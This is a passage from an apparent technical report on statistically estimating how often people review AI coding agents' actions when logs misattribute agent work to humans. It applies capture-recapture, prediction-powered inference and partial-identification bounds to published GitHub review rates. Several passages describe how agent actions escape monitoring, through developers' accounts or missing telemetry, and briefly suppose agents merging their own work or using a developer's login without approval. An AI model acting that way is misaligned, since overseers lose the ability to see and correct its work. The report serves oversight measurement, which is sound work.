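Every method above can miss agent actions. Suppose the investigators detect only 80% of the hidden agent actions in their sample and never mistake a human action for an agent's. The sample would then contain 50 hidden actions, not just the 40 they found, and the estimate for the whole log would rise from 8,000 to 10,000. The detection rate is usually unknown, so the organisation can say only that the log contains *at least* about 8,000 hidden actions, subject to sampling error.

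This lower limit doesn't apply to the oversight rate. If people had reviewed all ten of the missed actions, *θ* would be 76.0%, and if they had reviewed none, it would be 69.3%. The estimate of 74.3% could therefore be too low or too high, whereas the participation share could only fall or stay the same.

The lower limit also no longer holds if investigators attribute human actions to agents. The sample contains 360 human actions, so misattributing 2% of them would add about seven false finds to the 40 real ones. Matching billing records by time could easily cause errors of this size. Investigators can reduce these errors by treating a time match only as a reason to look further.

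Some entries will remain unresolved. If the investigators had been unable to settle 20 of the 360 entries they counted as human, the sample could contain 40 to 60 hidden actions, and the estimate for the whole log would be 8,000 to 12,000. When some farmers don't respond, Sang and colleagues treat response as a third phase of random sampling, which gives more weight to those who do. For a log, that would work only if unresolved entries resembled resolved ones. Investigators can't resolve the actions of an agent that left no records, so the range is safer.

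### Capture–recapture with several detectors

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between detectors to estimate how many cases they all missed. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what proportion of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one detector searches commit messages and finds 3,000 hidden agent actions in the running example, while another uses device records and finds 2,400. Both find 900 of the same actions. The message search thus found 900 of the device detector's 2,400, or 37.5%. If it finds 37.5% of *all* hidden actions, the total is 3,000 / 0.375 = 8,000. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

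3,000 × 2,400 / 900 = 8,000.

This estimate is right only if an action found by one detector is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, detectors often catch the same easy cases. If that raised the overlap to 1,800, the estimate would fall to 4,000, half the true number. If the detectors tended to catch different kinds of action and the overlap were only 450, the estimate would rise to 16,000.

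In the census's October 2025 snapshot, 78% of the commits from Claude Code's own account (21,971 of 28,154) also had its signature in the message. If the message search found 78% of all Claude Code commits, there would be about 1.08 million of them, rather than the 850,157 the census found. But if many commits leave neither trace, even 1.08 million is too low, and the overlap between the two traces can't be used to detect this.

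Theodoro's main experiment tested how well the method works when records are actually lost. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the two relays that carried the telemetry. The evidence came from the agent-side telemetry, the access logs of the systems the agents used, and the final state of those systems. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run appeared in none of these sources. The 95% interval still contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures would make it 269 of 300.

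Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of roughly 330. Each outage had removed the same actions from both of the other logs, so the logs agreed closely and appeared nearly complete.

The intervals also failed in other ways in Theodoro's simulations. In one, the logs lost records a fifth more often for operations that weren't visible in the final state. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. Matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate in one environment from 95% to 40%. An organisation can't spot such failures by looking at the estimate, so it has to examine how its detectors work. At least one detector should depend on a different kind of evidence from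 the others. For instance, commit signatures and an agent's configuration files both depend on what the developer chooses to leave in the project, while a provider's billing records don't.

Even a correct count of hidden actions doesn't give their oversight rate. To estimate that rate, the organisation would have to apply capture–recapture separately to reviewed and unreviewed actions, and the detectors would have to be independent within each group.

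A random sample avoids the independence problem, because chance alone determines which entries are in it. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call such a sample an "anchor stream" and combine it with a list that contains only known cases. They applied this to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. Reviewers then read the medical records of a random 200 patients and found 19 recurrences that weren't among the 64. Those 19 came from 188 sampled patients without a confirmed report, out of 965 such patients altogether, so the estimated total is

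64 + 19 × 965 / 188 = 161.5,

with a 95% interval of 130 to 204. The hospital reports had found only about 40% of the recurrences.

The 400-entry check uses the same formula. The log's 20,000 agent entries are the known cases and the 40 finds are the new ones, so the estimate is 20,000 + 40 × 80,000 / 400 = 28,000 agent actions. The list of known cases does not need to be representative, so the method suits a log that records some agents well and others hardly at all. However, Doerfler and colleagues assume that the reviewers of the random sample make no mistakes.

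### Adding a classifier to the hand checks

An organisation might also train a classifier to guess which human-logged entries are the agent's. Its guesses will contain errors, but it can label all 80,000 entries at little cost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to combine many such guesses with a few trusted labels. For a share, the estimate is

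average guess over all entries − average of (guess − truth) over the checked entries.

The second term measures how far the classifier overstates the share, and subtracting it removes the bias however bad the classifier is. The checked entries must come from the same population as the rest, and the classifier must not have been trained on them. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. The 400-entry check is a special case in which the log serves as the classifier. It attributes none of the 80,000 entries to the agent, and the sample shows that this share of zero is 10 points too low.

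But a bad classifier can make the interval wider. The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested found around half of the agent commits, and about a third of the commits it flagged were really the agent's. In the example, a classifier about that good might flag 12,000 of the 80,000 entries, or 15%. Among the 400 checked entries, it would flag 60, of which 20 were really the agent's, and miss another 20 agent entries. It would therefore count 60 agent entries instead of 40, which overstates the share by 20 / 400, or 5 points. The corrected estimate is 10%, as before, but the interval is ±3.8 points, compared with ±2.9 from the hand checks alone.

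The usual remedy is to multiply the classifier's guesses by a factor, *λ* (lambda), in both terms. *λ* is close to 1 for a good classifier and close to 0 for a useless one. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed *λ* leaves the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the hand labels alone. Here the best *λ* is about 0.27, which gives an interval of ±2.8 points, so this classifier barely helps. A classifier that found 36 of the 40 hidden actions with only four false alarms would halve the interval to ±1.4.

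The log's own labels are more helpful than this classifier. Suppose the organisation hand-labels 500 entries chosen at random from the whole log and estimates that the agent took 28% of all actions. The hand labels alone give an interval of about ±3.9 points. Using them to estimate the log's sensitivity for the Rogan–Gladen correction, with specificity known to be perfect, gives ±3.0, and prediction-powered inference gives ±2.4. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, which helps explain why its intervals were much narrower in their comparison of language models. The proof requires the hand-labelled entries to be a random part of the same data. If they come from another team or month, the Rogan–Gladen correction is safer.

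Recent versions of the method also use the classifier to decide which entries people should check. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, split a single budget between human labels and several predictors of different cost, and request more human labels where the predictors are less certain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines language models' labels with human checks, and adjusts which items people check as results come in. Its intervals remain valid however often someone looks at them, so an organisation could stop checking as soon as the interval was narrow enough.

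When some entries are more likely to be checked than others, each checked entry has to be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. An entry with a 1% chance counts as 100 entries, and one with a 10% chance counts as 10. Entries that look human can have a low chance of selection, but not zero, or the estimate will leave out any hidden agent actions among them.

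## Bounds when the error rates are not fully known

An organisation may know that its log records some agent actions as human, but not how many or how often people reviewed them. It can then calculate only the lowest and highest values the true oversight rate could have. Economists call this approach partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if the data and the stated assumptions leave more than one value possible. The organisation reports the whole range and narrows it only with assumptions it can defend.

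### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed the modern form of the method from 1989, starting with surveys with missing answers. Suppose 60% of the people in a survey say they own a car, 20% say they don't, and 20% don't answer. The true share of owners is 60% if none of those who didn't answer own a car, and 80% if all of them do. The width of such a range equals the share of missing answers, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. A larger survey with the same share of missing answers would not narrow it.

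Researchers often report a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Three quarters of the people who answered own a car, so the estimate would be 75%. According to the same paper, this added precision may make the result much less credible. The equivalent assumption for an oversight rate is that people reviewed hidden and visible actions equally often.

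Hidden agent actions can be treated like missing answers. In the earlier formula, *θ* = (1 − *m*)*r* + *mh*, the review rate *h* of the hidden actions must be between 0 and 1. If the miss rate *m* is known, then

(1 − *m*)*r* ≤ *θ* ≤ (1 − *m*)*r* + *m*.

This range is *m* wide. With 8,000 hidden actions in the running example, *m* is 28.6% and the true rate is between 64.3% and 92.9%.

Even if *m* is unknown, the log limits the possibilities. All the hidden actions are among the 80,000 entries logged as human, of which people reviewed 48,000 and did not review 32,000. Let *H*₁ be the number of hidden actions that people reviewed and *H*₀ the number that they didn't. Then

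*θ* = (18,000 + *H*₁) / (20,000 + *H*₁ + *H*₀),

where *H*₁ is at most 48,000 and *H*₀ is at most 32,000. Each reviewed hidden action raises the rate and each unreviewed one lowers it. The rate is therefore lowest if the agent took all 32,000 unreviewed actions and none of the reviewed ones:

18,000 / 52,000 = 34.6%.

It is highest if the agent took all 48,000 reviewed actions and none of the unreviewed ones:

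66,000 / 68,000 = 97.1%.

These worst-case bounds still assume that the log never records a human action as the agent's and that it correctly records which actions a person reviewed. Manski (2003) stresses in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that some assumptions are unavoidable, because data alone are never enough to draw conclusions about a population.

### What each assumption adds

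Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the usual procedure as starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the range. Readers can then see how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. In the running example, the steps are:

| Assumption added | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Width in points |
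|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit on hidden actions | 34.6% | 97.1% | 62.4 |
| The log hides exactly 8,000 agent actions | 64.3% | 92.9% | 28.6 |
| People reviewed hidden actions no more often than visible ones | 64.3% | 90.0% | 25.7 |

Most of the gain comes from limiting the number of hidden actions. The organisation doesn't need the exact number, because "at most 8,000" gives the same range as "exactly 8,000". *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests that such limits could come from earlier studies, administrative records or theory. For a log, the AI provider's usage records might show that agents took 28,000 actions in total, even if nobody can match them to individual entries. A random subsample could also supply a limit.

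A limit borrowed from an earlier study may be too loose to narrow the range. In the project that used agents to write a computer-checked proof, 71.6% of the agents' commits carried no mark of the agent. If the organisation assumed only that its own miss rate was no higher than 71.6%, its range would still be 34.6% to 97.1%, because the lowest value requires a miss rate of 61.5% and the highest requires 70.6%, both below the limit.

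The third assumption lowers the top of the range from 92.9% to 90% but leaves the bottom at 64.3%, so it doesn't help an organisation show that its oversight is adequate. The assumption would be reasonable if hidden agents could merge their own work through developers' accounts. It would probably be wrong in a project like crewAI, where people approved pull requests attributed to a person much more often than those attributed to an agent.

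To raise the lowest possible rate, the organisation needs evidence that people reviewed some of the hidden actions. Suppose the usage records place 2,000 of the 8,000 in repositories whose settings block any change until a second person approves it. If people gave those approvals, the lowest possible rate rises to 20,000 / 28,000, or 71.4%. The organisation can check the settings, which makes this assumption easier to defend than a general belief about how carefully people review each other's work.

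### Errors in both directions

Wrong data are harder to handle than missing data, because a researcher can't see which values are wrong. Horowitz and Manski worked out bounds for this case in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), published in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. The bounds require only an upper limit, *λ* (lambda), on the share of wrong values. If the recorded share is *s* and nothing else is known about the errors, the true share is between *s* − *λ* and *s* + *λ*, within the limits of 0% and 100%.

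Horowitz and Manski's example is US household income in 1989. Official figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000, but the Census Bureau had estimated the missing incomes. It had failed to interview 4.5% of households, and up to another 7.6% had given incomplete answers, so *λ* was 12.1%. The true share below $30,000 could therefore have been anywhere from 39.4% to 63.6%. If the errors were unrelated to households' true incomes, the range would narrow to 44.8% to 58.6%. Horowitz and Manski call data contaminated when this assumption holds and corrupted when it may not. It is safer to treat an action log as corrupted, because agent actions that nobody reviewed may be more likely to be mislabelled.

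The formula applies directly to the share of all work in which a human took part, which is 98% in the log. If up to 8% of the actor labels are wrong in either direction, the true share is between 90% and 100%. If the only errors are agent actions logged as human, the true share is between 90% and 98%.

The oversight rate is more sensitive to labeling errors because they also change which actions are in the denominator. *Food Stamps and Food Insecurity* (Gundersen and Kreider, 2007) gives formulas for this case. If up to 8% of labels could be wrong, in either direction, the oversight rate in the running example is between 64.3% and 100%. The upper bound reaches 100% once 2% of labels could be wrong, because the 2,000 unreviewed actions logged as the agent's might all have been human.

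Knowing the total number of agent actions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the provider's records establish that agents took 28,000 actions, but the log may contain any number of errors in both directions. All 18,000 reviewed actions under the agent's name could then have been human, with 26,000 unreviewed agent actions logged as human, which would make the true oversight rate zero. A rate of 100% would also be possible. If checks show that at most 4% of the entries logged as the agent's, or 800 entries, were human, the rate must be between 61.4% and 95.7%. A small sample of agent-labelled entries is therefore worth checking even if the total is certain.

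Molinari's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions with Misclassified Data* (2008) shows how to use more detailed knowledge of the errors, through a matrix of error rates like the one used earlier to correct the oversight rate. An organisation that doesn't know the exact entries can give a range for each, then find every set of true counts that fits both the ranges and the log. *Skip sequencing* (2008) shows that Horowitz and Manski's limit on the overall share of errors is equivalent to one particular restriction on the error rates. The matrix also allows different limits for reviewed and unreviewed actions.

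For example, suppose that the log correctly labels between 80% and 95% of reviewed agent actions, but only between 20% and 40% of unreviewed ones. If it never labels a human action as the agent's, the number of reviewed agent actions is between 18,000 / 0.95 and 18,000 / 0.80, or about 18,900 to 22,500. The number of unreviewed ones is between 2,000 / 0.40 and 2,000 / 0.20, or 5,000 to 10,000. Combining the extremes gives an oversight rate of 65.5% to 81.8%. If the log could also mislabel up to 1% of human actions, the upper bound would rise to 83.8%. Even these rough ranges show that the recorded 90% is too high.

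### Adding sampling error

The limit on hidden actions may itself be an estimate. In the 400-entry check, 10% of the sampled entries were hidden agent actions, and the upper end of the Wilson interval was 13.3%. If the organisation accepts these figures but doubts the reviews recorded for the hidden actions, perhaps because the developer who ran the agent did some of those reviews, it can't use the sample to estimate *h*, but it can still calculate bounds. At 13.3%, about 10,700 agent actions would be logged as human, and the true rate would be between 58.7% and 93.5%.

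The range widens at both ends as the number of hidden actions rises, so it is too narrow only if that number is too low. The organisation could therefore use a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is 12.7% for this sample. The lowest possible rate would then be 59.6%.

In other cases, the two ends of the range of possible values move in the same direction. The organisation then has to choose between a confidence interval with a 95% chance of containing the whole range and one with at least a 95% chance of containing the true value, which is somewhere in that range. Imbens and Manski (2004) proposed the second kind in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* and showed that it can be shorter than the first.

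Suppose the organisation knows that the miss rate is 28.6%, but estimates the review rate for visible actions from a random sample of 400, of which people reviewed 90%. The estimated range is again 64.3% to 92.9%, and each end has a standard error of 1.07 points. To cover the whole range, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from 62.2% to 95.0%.

A 95% interval for the true value needs to extend only 1.645 standard errors beyond each end of the range, which gives 62.5% to 94.6%. If the range is wide, the true value can be near at most one end. If it is at the bottom, the interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, so the full 5% chance of error can go to that side. The same applies at the top. The interval must extend beyond both ends because nobody knows which end the true value is near.

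This shortcut fails when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. The chance of covering it can fall from 95% to almost 90%. Imbens and Manski corrected for this by using a multiplier between 1.645 and 1.96 that depends on the width of the range. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result depends on an unnoticed assumption that the estimate of the width becomes extremely precise as the true width approaches zero. The assumption holds when the width is the share of missing data, because a sample will have almost no missing data if almost none is missing overall. *Confidence Sets for Some Partially Identified Parameters* gives an interval that, like one of Stoye's, works without the assumption.

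In the example, switching between the two kinds of interval moves each end of the range by less than half a point, while the range is almost 29 points wide. Sampling error is a minor part of the uncertainty here, so auditing more of the visible actions would barely narrow the range.

### The tipping point

An organisation may want to know only whether its true oversight rate is above some minimum, such as 80%. It can then calculate how many hidden actions would bring the rate down to that level. If people reviewed none of the hidden actions, the number *x* satisfies

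18,000 / (20,000 + *x*) = 0.80,

which gives *x* = 2,500. This is the tipping point, and it is only 3.1% of the 80,000 entries logged as human. If more than 3.1% of those entries could be unreviewed agent actions, the organisation can't rule out a true rate below 80%.

The tipping point is higher if people reviewed some of the hidden actions. For a minimum rate *t*, with *h* below *t*, it is

*H* = 20,000 × (*r* − *t*) / (*t* − *h*).

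| Minimum rate | None of the hidden actions reviewed | 35% reviewed | 60% reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 1,176 (1.5%) | 2,000 (2.5%) | 4,000 (5.0%) |
| 80% | 2,500 (3.1%) | 4,444 (5.6%) | 10,000 (12.5%) |
| 75% | 4,000 (5.0%) | 7,500 (9.4%) | 20,000 (25.0%) |

The percentages in brackets are shares of the 80,000 entries logged as human. If people reviewed at least the minimum share of hidden actions, the oversight rate could not fall below that minimum, however many actions were hidden.

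The tipping point is useful because the organisation can compare it with evidence. *AgenTag* found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of the pull requests that a public dataset labelled as human. For an organisation with a similar share, a tipping point of 3.1% would be plausible, although its people may have reviewed some of those actions. In the running example, people had reviewed 35% of the hidden actions found by the 400-entry check, which gives a tipping point of 5.6%. The check's interval for the hidden share starts at 7.4%, above the tipping point, so the true rate is probably below 80%.

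An oversight rate is easier to defend when few agent actions are logged as human. If 95 independent random checks of human-labelled entries found no agent actions, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of those entries that were agent actions would be about 3.1%. The organisation could then say with 95% confidence that its true oversight rate was at least 80%, without assuming anything about how often people reviewed the mislabelled actions.

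### A precedent from food assistance

Researchers have used these methods on a problem with almost the same structure. The US Food Stamp Program, now called SNAP, helps poor households buy food. In surveys, households that receive this help report more trouble getting enough food than eligible households that don't. But many recipients fail to report that they receive it, just as a log can fail to record that an agent acted. In one comparison of survey answers with official records, 12.0% of responses were false denials of receiving food stamps and 0.3% were false claims of receiving them.

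Gundersen and Kreider studied 2,707 low-income households with children, using a survey from December 2003. Of the 1,113 that reported receiving food stamps, 52.3% were food insecure, meaning they had too little money to be sure of getting enough food. Of the others, 34.4% were food insecure. Gundersen and Kreider then asked what the food insecurity rate among true recipients could be if up to a given share of all households had misreported whether they received food stamps.

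| Share of households that may have misreported | Errors in either direction | Only unreported receipt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% to 59.5% | 46.6% to 57.5% |
| 10% | 37.0% to 69.1% | 42.1% to 61.6% |
| 25% | 0% to 100% | 32.5% to 68.1% |

The last column uses the same formula as the one-way bounds for the oversight rate, with reported recipients in place of visible agent actions and food insecurity in place of review. Ruling out false claims of receipt tightens the bounds only a little when few households could have misreported, but a lot when many could have.

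Gundersen and Kreider also calculated how much possible misreporting would undermine the claim that recipients are more often food insecure than eligible non-recipients. If errors can go in either direction, the data no longer support the claim once more than 7.1% of households could have misreported. If the only errors are unreported receipt, the limit is about 10% (the paper's table gives 10.1% and its text 9.1%). Records had shown errors in about 12% of responses, so the researchers concluded that the claim was not secure, even though the 17.9-point gap between the two groups was statistically significant at the 1% level.

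The later study *Identifying the Effects of SNAP (Food Stamps) on Child Health Outcomes* (Kreider, Pepper and colleagues, 2012) used an official total to bound the error rates in a survey of 4,418 eligible children. The reported participation rate was 45.6%. Official records showed about 11 million children receiving benefits, out of an estimated 22 million eligible, so the true rate was about 50%. An organisation could similarly use its AI provider's usage records.

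The study asked how much SNAP changes the share of children in food-insecure households. This question is harder because researchers can't observe what would have happened to recipients without the benefits, so the bounds had to allow for this as well as for misreporting. With only the official total to limit the errors, the effect could have been anything from a fall of 90 percentage points to a rise of 90. Assuming that nobody falsely claimed to receive benefits narrowed the range from 180 points to about 109. Also assuming that recipients would have been at least as badly off as non-recipients under the same conditions narrowed it to about 69, but SNAP could still have either raised or lowered food insecurity.

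Kreider and colleagues added the assumption that food insecurity doesn't become more common as income rises. They then estimated that SNAP reduced food insecurity by at least 2.7 percentage points, although this lower limit was not statistically different from zero. They could conclude that SNAP helped only if no more than about 6% of households had misreported. If none had, the reduction would have been at least 12.8 percentage points.

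The official total was much less informative on its own than it might appear. Even if the true participation rate had equalled the reported one, the range would still have been about 180 points wide, because false claims of receipt and unreported receipt could have cancelled out. An organisation whose log agrees with its provider's total faces the same problem until it checks for errors in both directions.

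Better data can strengthen the conclusion. In *Partial identification methods for evaluating food assistance programs*, Gundersen, Kreider and Pepper used a survey that interviewed the same households repeatedly, which reduced uncertainty about who actually received benefits. They found that SNAP lowered food insecurity among households with children by at least six percentage points.

### Probabilities instead of limits

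Epidemiologists often handle unknown error rates with probabilistic bias analysis. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each error rate, draws one value from each, and corrects the data as if those values were true. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst reports the median of the corrected results and the interval containing the middle 95%. A full analysis also adds ordinary sampling error. The method produces a best estimate, which bounds do not, and it gives extreme combinations of error rates less weight than moderate ones.

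Suppose two analysts apply the method to the running example. Both believe that between 4,000 and 12,000 agent actions were logged as human. The first thinks that people reviewed between 20% and 50% of those actions, and the second thinks between 60% and 90%. Both analysts treat all values within each of their ranges as equally likely.

| | Median oversight rate | Middle 95% of results |
|---|---:|---:|
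| First analyst | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| Second analyst | 86% | 80% to 90% |

The two intervals barely overlap, although both analysts used the same log and the same range for the number of hidden actions. The log can't show which analyst is right, because both sets of beliefs fit its counts perfectly, and another million entries of the same kind wouldn't help. If the analysts agreed on the number of hidden actions but assumed nothing about reviews, the bounds would be 56.3% to 93.8%.

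Supporters of bounds object to this kind of precision because it comes from the analyst's beliefs. Molinari notes that the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl warned in 1950 against choosing assumptions because they produce a definite answer. Horowitz and Manski similarly argue against publishing a single estimate with no limit on the errors, since nobody can then tell how far off it might be.

Bounds can also be too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953, but abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. The textbook adds that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero. A range of 34.6% to 97.1% for an oversight rate has a similar weakness. The rate is 34.6% only if agents took all 32,000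 unreviewed actions logged as human, which would be hard to believe in a company where people still write code.

The disagreement matters less when the distributions come from evidence about the same log. If the first analyst's range of 20% to 50% came from a random sample of hidden actions, the narrower result would reflect something the organisation had measured. Distributions based on another company's log or an expert's impression deserve less trust. An analyst who uses them should at least repeat the calculation with different ones, and should also consider whether the error rates are related, because drawing them separately treats them as independent. If the teams that hide the most agent actions also review the fewest, separate draws make the worst outcomes look rarer than they are.

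Bounds are also sometimes narrow enough to settle a decision without probabilities. With at most 8,000 hidden actions, the running example's oversight rate is certainly above 60% and below 95%, provided the recorded reviews are genuine and the log doesn't label human actions as the agent's. If the required minimum is 80%, the bounds don't show whether the rate meets it, and the two analysts would probably disagree. The organisation could resolve the disagreement by checking whether people reviewed the hidden actions.

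## What the bounds say about published oversight figures

Outsiders can apply these bounds to a published oversight rate without seeing the log behind it. When a share *m* of the agent's actions is hidden, the true rate is at least (1 − *m*)*r*. A claim that the true rate is at least *f* is therefore safe only if

*m* ≤ 1 − *f* / *r*.

Even a reader who doesn't know *m* can use this to see how much misattribution the claim could withstand.

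### Merged pull requests on public GitHub

Amplifying tracks the work that coding agents visibly do on public GitHub. Its *Coding Agents* reports that 55.7% of 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 had a human reviewer. Its *Autonomy* reports 45.5% of 268 pull requests for 16 July to 14 August. A pull request counts as reviewed if a reviewer who is neither its author nor a bot appears on it. Both figures cover only "significant" repositories, which belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars (bookmarks left by other users).

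The rates differ widely between agents:

| Agent | May–June, significant repositories | July–August, significant repositories | July–August, all repositories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% | 66.7% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% | 31.7% |
| Amazon Q Developer | not listed | 41.7% | 35.0% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
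| Jules | 37.5% | withheld | 18.4% |
| ZCode | not listed | 13.3% | 14.2% |

The Amazon Q sample stretches back a year, so Amplifying leaves it out of the 45.5%.

The 45.5% is an average over a mix of agents set by the sampling design, which gives little weight to how much people use each one. Most agents contribute 120 requests, however many they opened, and the combined rate then depends on how many of those are in significant repositories. Weighting the agents by actual use could raise or lower the average substantially, since Copilot's rate is six times ZCode's.

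Leaving out small repositories also raises the rate. Across all repositories, 239 of the 807 requests (about 30%) from the seven agents with 30-day samples had a human reviewer. A claim that people review at least 40% of agents' merged pull requests would be false for this wider sample, even if no requests were hidden.

The drop from 55.7% to 45.5% may not mean that oversight declined, because the mix of agents changed between the two periods. For the five agents with a published rate in both, the simple average fell by only four points, from 55.9% to 51.7%, and Claude Code's rate rose by 11 points. Amplifying also calls the index a preview whose numbers can change as it adds agents and refines its searches. Hidden requests add further uncertainty, because if *m* is above 9.2% in both periods, the two ranges overlap and the true rate may not have fallen at all.

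### How much misattribution the 45.5% can withstand

For the significant repositories, a claim of "at least 40%" requires *m* to be at most 12.1% (1 − 40 / 45.5 = 0.121), or slightly less than one hidden agent request for every seven visible ones. Sampling error also weakens the claim. If the 268 requests were a simple random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 39.7% to 51.5%, so the claim would be borderline even with no hidden requests.

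The table shows the range for each period at several miss rates, ignoring sampling error.

| Miss rate | May–June (recorded rate 55.7%) | July–August (recorded rate 45.5%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 52.9% to 57.9% | 43.2% to 48.2% |
| 12.1% | 48.9% to 61.0% | 40.0% to 52.1% |
| 31% | 38.4% to 69.4% | 31.4% to 62.4% |
| 71.6% | 15.8% to 87.4% | 12.9% to 84.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% to 95.6% | 4.6% to 94.6% |

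Miss rates well above 12.1% are plausible. The 31% rate comes from the earlier example of a mostly human log, where agents produced 5% of the entries labelled human, about the share that *AgenTag* found. The 71.6% rate is the share of agent commits that were unmarked in the project that wrote a computer-checked proof. Even 90% is possible for some agents and methods, since searching for commits from Claude Code's own account misses roughly 95% of the commits Claude Code makes.

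Amplifying doesn't estimate *m*, but its *Methodology* explains why it can't detect many agent pull requests. Some agents work through their own account, some usually sign their work, and Codex leaves data that links a request to a task on OpenAI's servers. But 12 of the 34 tracked agents leave no signal that Amplifying can detect because they work through the developer's identity, including Windsurf, which runs in a code editor, and Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal. The count of agent-opened pull requests omits agents that run only in a terminal because the user opens the request.

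The 35% figure (12 of 34) is the share of agents that are invisible, not the share of requests that are missed. One invisible agent could have more users than several visible ones combined, or hardly any. Some requests from visible agents also go undetected because developers squash commits or switch attribution off.

Amplifying advises readers to treat every figure as a floor. This is sound for the count of agents' pull requests, since finding more can only increase it, but not for the review rate, which hidden pull requests can raise or lower when they are included.

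Mislabelling human work as an agent's has a much smaller effect here. Amplifying assumes that its false-match rate is close to the 0.25% to 2% that Robbes and colleagues found when they checked a similar method by hand. At 2%, about five of the 268 requests would be human ones. Removing them would put the rate between 44.5% and 46.4%, depending on whether people had reviewed those five.

### Academic studies of the same question

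Academic estimates of how often people review agents' pull requests range far more widely than Amplifying's two figures:

| Source | Agent pull requests | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 200 from Codex and Cursor | Visible human feedback or edits | 1% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 156 merged, from Copilot and Devin | Visible human feedback or edits | 35% |
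| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 | A review in which only people took part | 5.7% |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 | Any recorded participation by a person | 30.1% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged, in public projects | Human review | under 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged, in public projects | Human review | nearing 86% |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,059 in five projects | A review or comment from another account | 89% |

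These figures range from 1% to 89% even before any adjustment for hidden requests. That range is nearly as wide as the one for Amplifying's figure at a miss rate of 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Duma and colleagues' two figures describe the same requests, but the second is five times the first. Qi and colleagues' 89% would be about 74% without the AI reviews posted from a maintainer's account.

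Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between what Agarwal and colleagues found in early 2026 and what Amplifying found that summer. The two studies used different projects and mixes of agents, and Amplifying sampled each agent equally, which gives extra weight to less common agents. Human review may also have become less common between the studies. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same requests, which would help explain the gap.

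The studies also suggest that the true rate could plausibly lie near either end of a wide bound. Suppose half of all agent requests are hidden and Amplifying's 45.5% applies to the other half. If people reviewed the hidden requests as often as Agarwal and colleagues found for human requests, about 86%, the true rate would be 65.8%. If they reviewed them as rarely as the Codex and Cursor requests in the table, it would be 23.3%. Either comparison could be the better guide, because hidden requests carry a person's name, as human requests do, but many also come from developers who submit an agent's work themselves, as the Codex and Cursor requests typically did.

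### Reviews that leave no record

Missing oversight and unrecorded oversight look the same in GitHub data. Suppose a developer runs Claude Code in a terminal, reads every line it writes, tests the result, then opens a pull request under their own name and merges it. GitHub shows one author and no reviewer. It would show the same if the developer had merged the code unread, or if the agent had opened and merged the request with the developer's login.

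The records can't show that an agent merges its own work without a person's approval, although Amplifying interprets a high merge rate with a low review rate as a sign of this. Claude Code fits the pattern, because projects merged 91.5% of its requests and only a third of the merged ones in the May–June sample had a human reviewer. But merge rates include developers who merge their own work in one-person repositories, as Amplifying notes elsewhere, and such a developer may have read the code carefully.

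The account that opens a request also affects how agents compare. Copilot's coding agent opens requests under its own account, so the developer who assigned the task isn't the author and their review counts. If that developer reads the same code from an agent in a terminal and then opens the request, that reading doesn't count toward the rate. This may explain part of the gap between Copilot's 79.5% and Claude Code's 44.4%. The account can't be the whole reason, because Devin also has its own and people reviewed only 32% of its requests.

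The size of the effect depends on how many requests without a recorded reviewer the developer had in fact read. If that share is *u*, the proportion of visible requests that any person read is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

The 45.5% figure rises to 72.8% if developers read half of the apparently unreviewed requests, and to 100% if they read them all. Unrecorded reading can only raise the figure, but hidden requests can raise or lower it. Allowing for both, and setting *m* at 12.1%, puts the share of requests that somebody read between 40% and 100%.

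A second person checked the agent's work in 45.5% of the visible requests, and self-review doesn't affect that figure. How often agents' code went into a project unread can't be determined from these records. Among the visible requests, it was at most 54.5%, the share with no reviewer.

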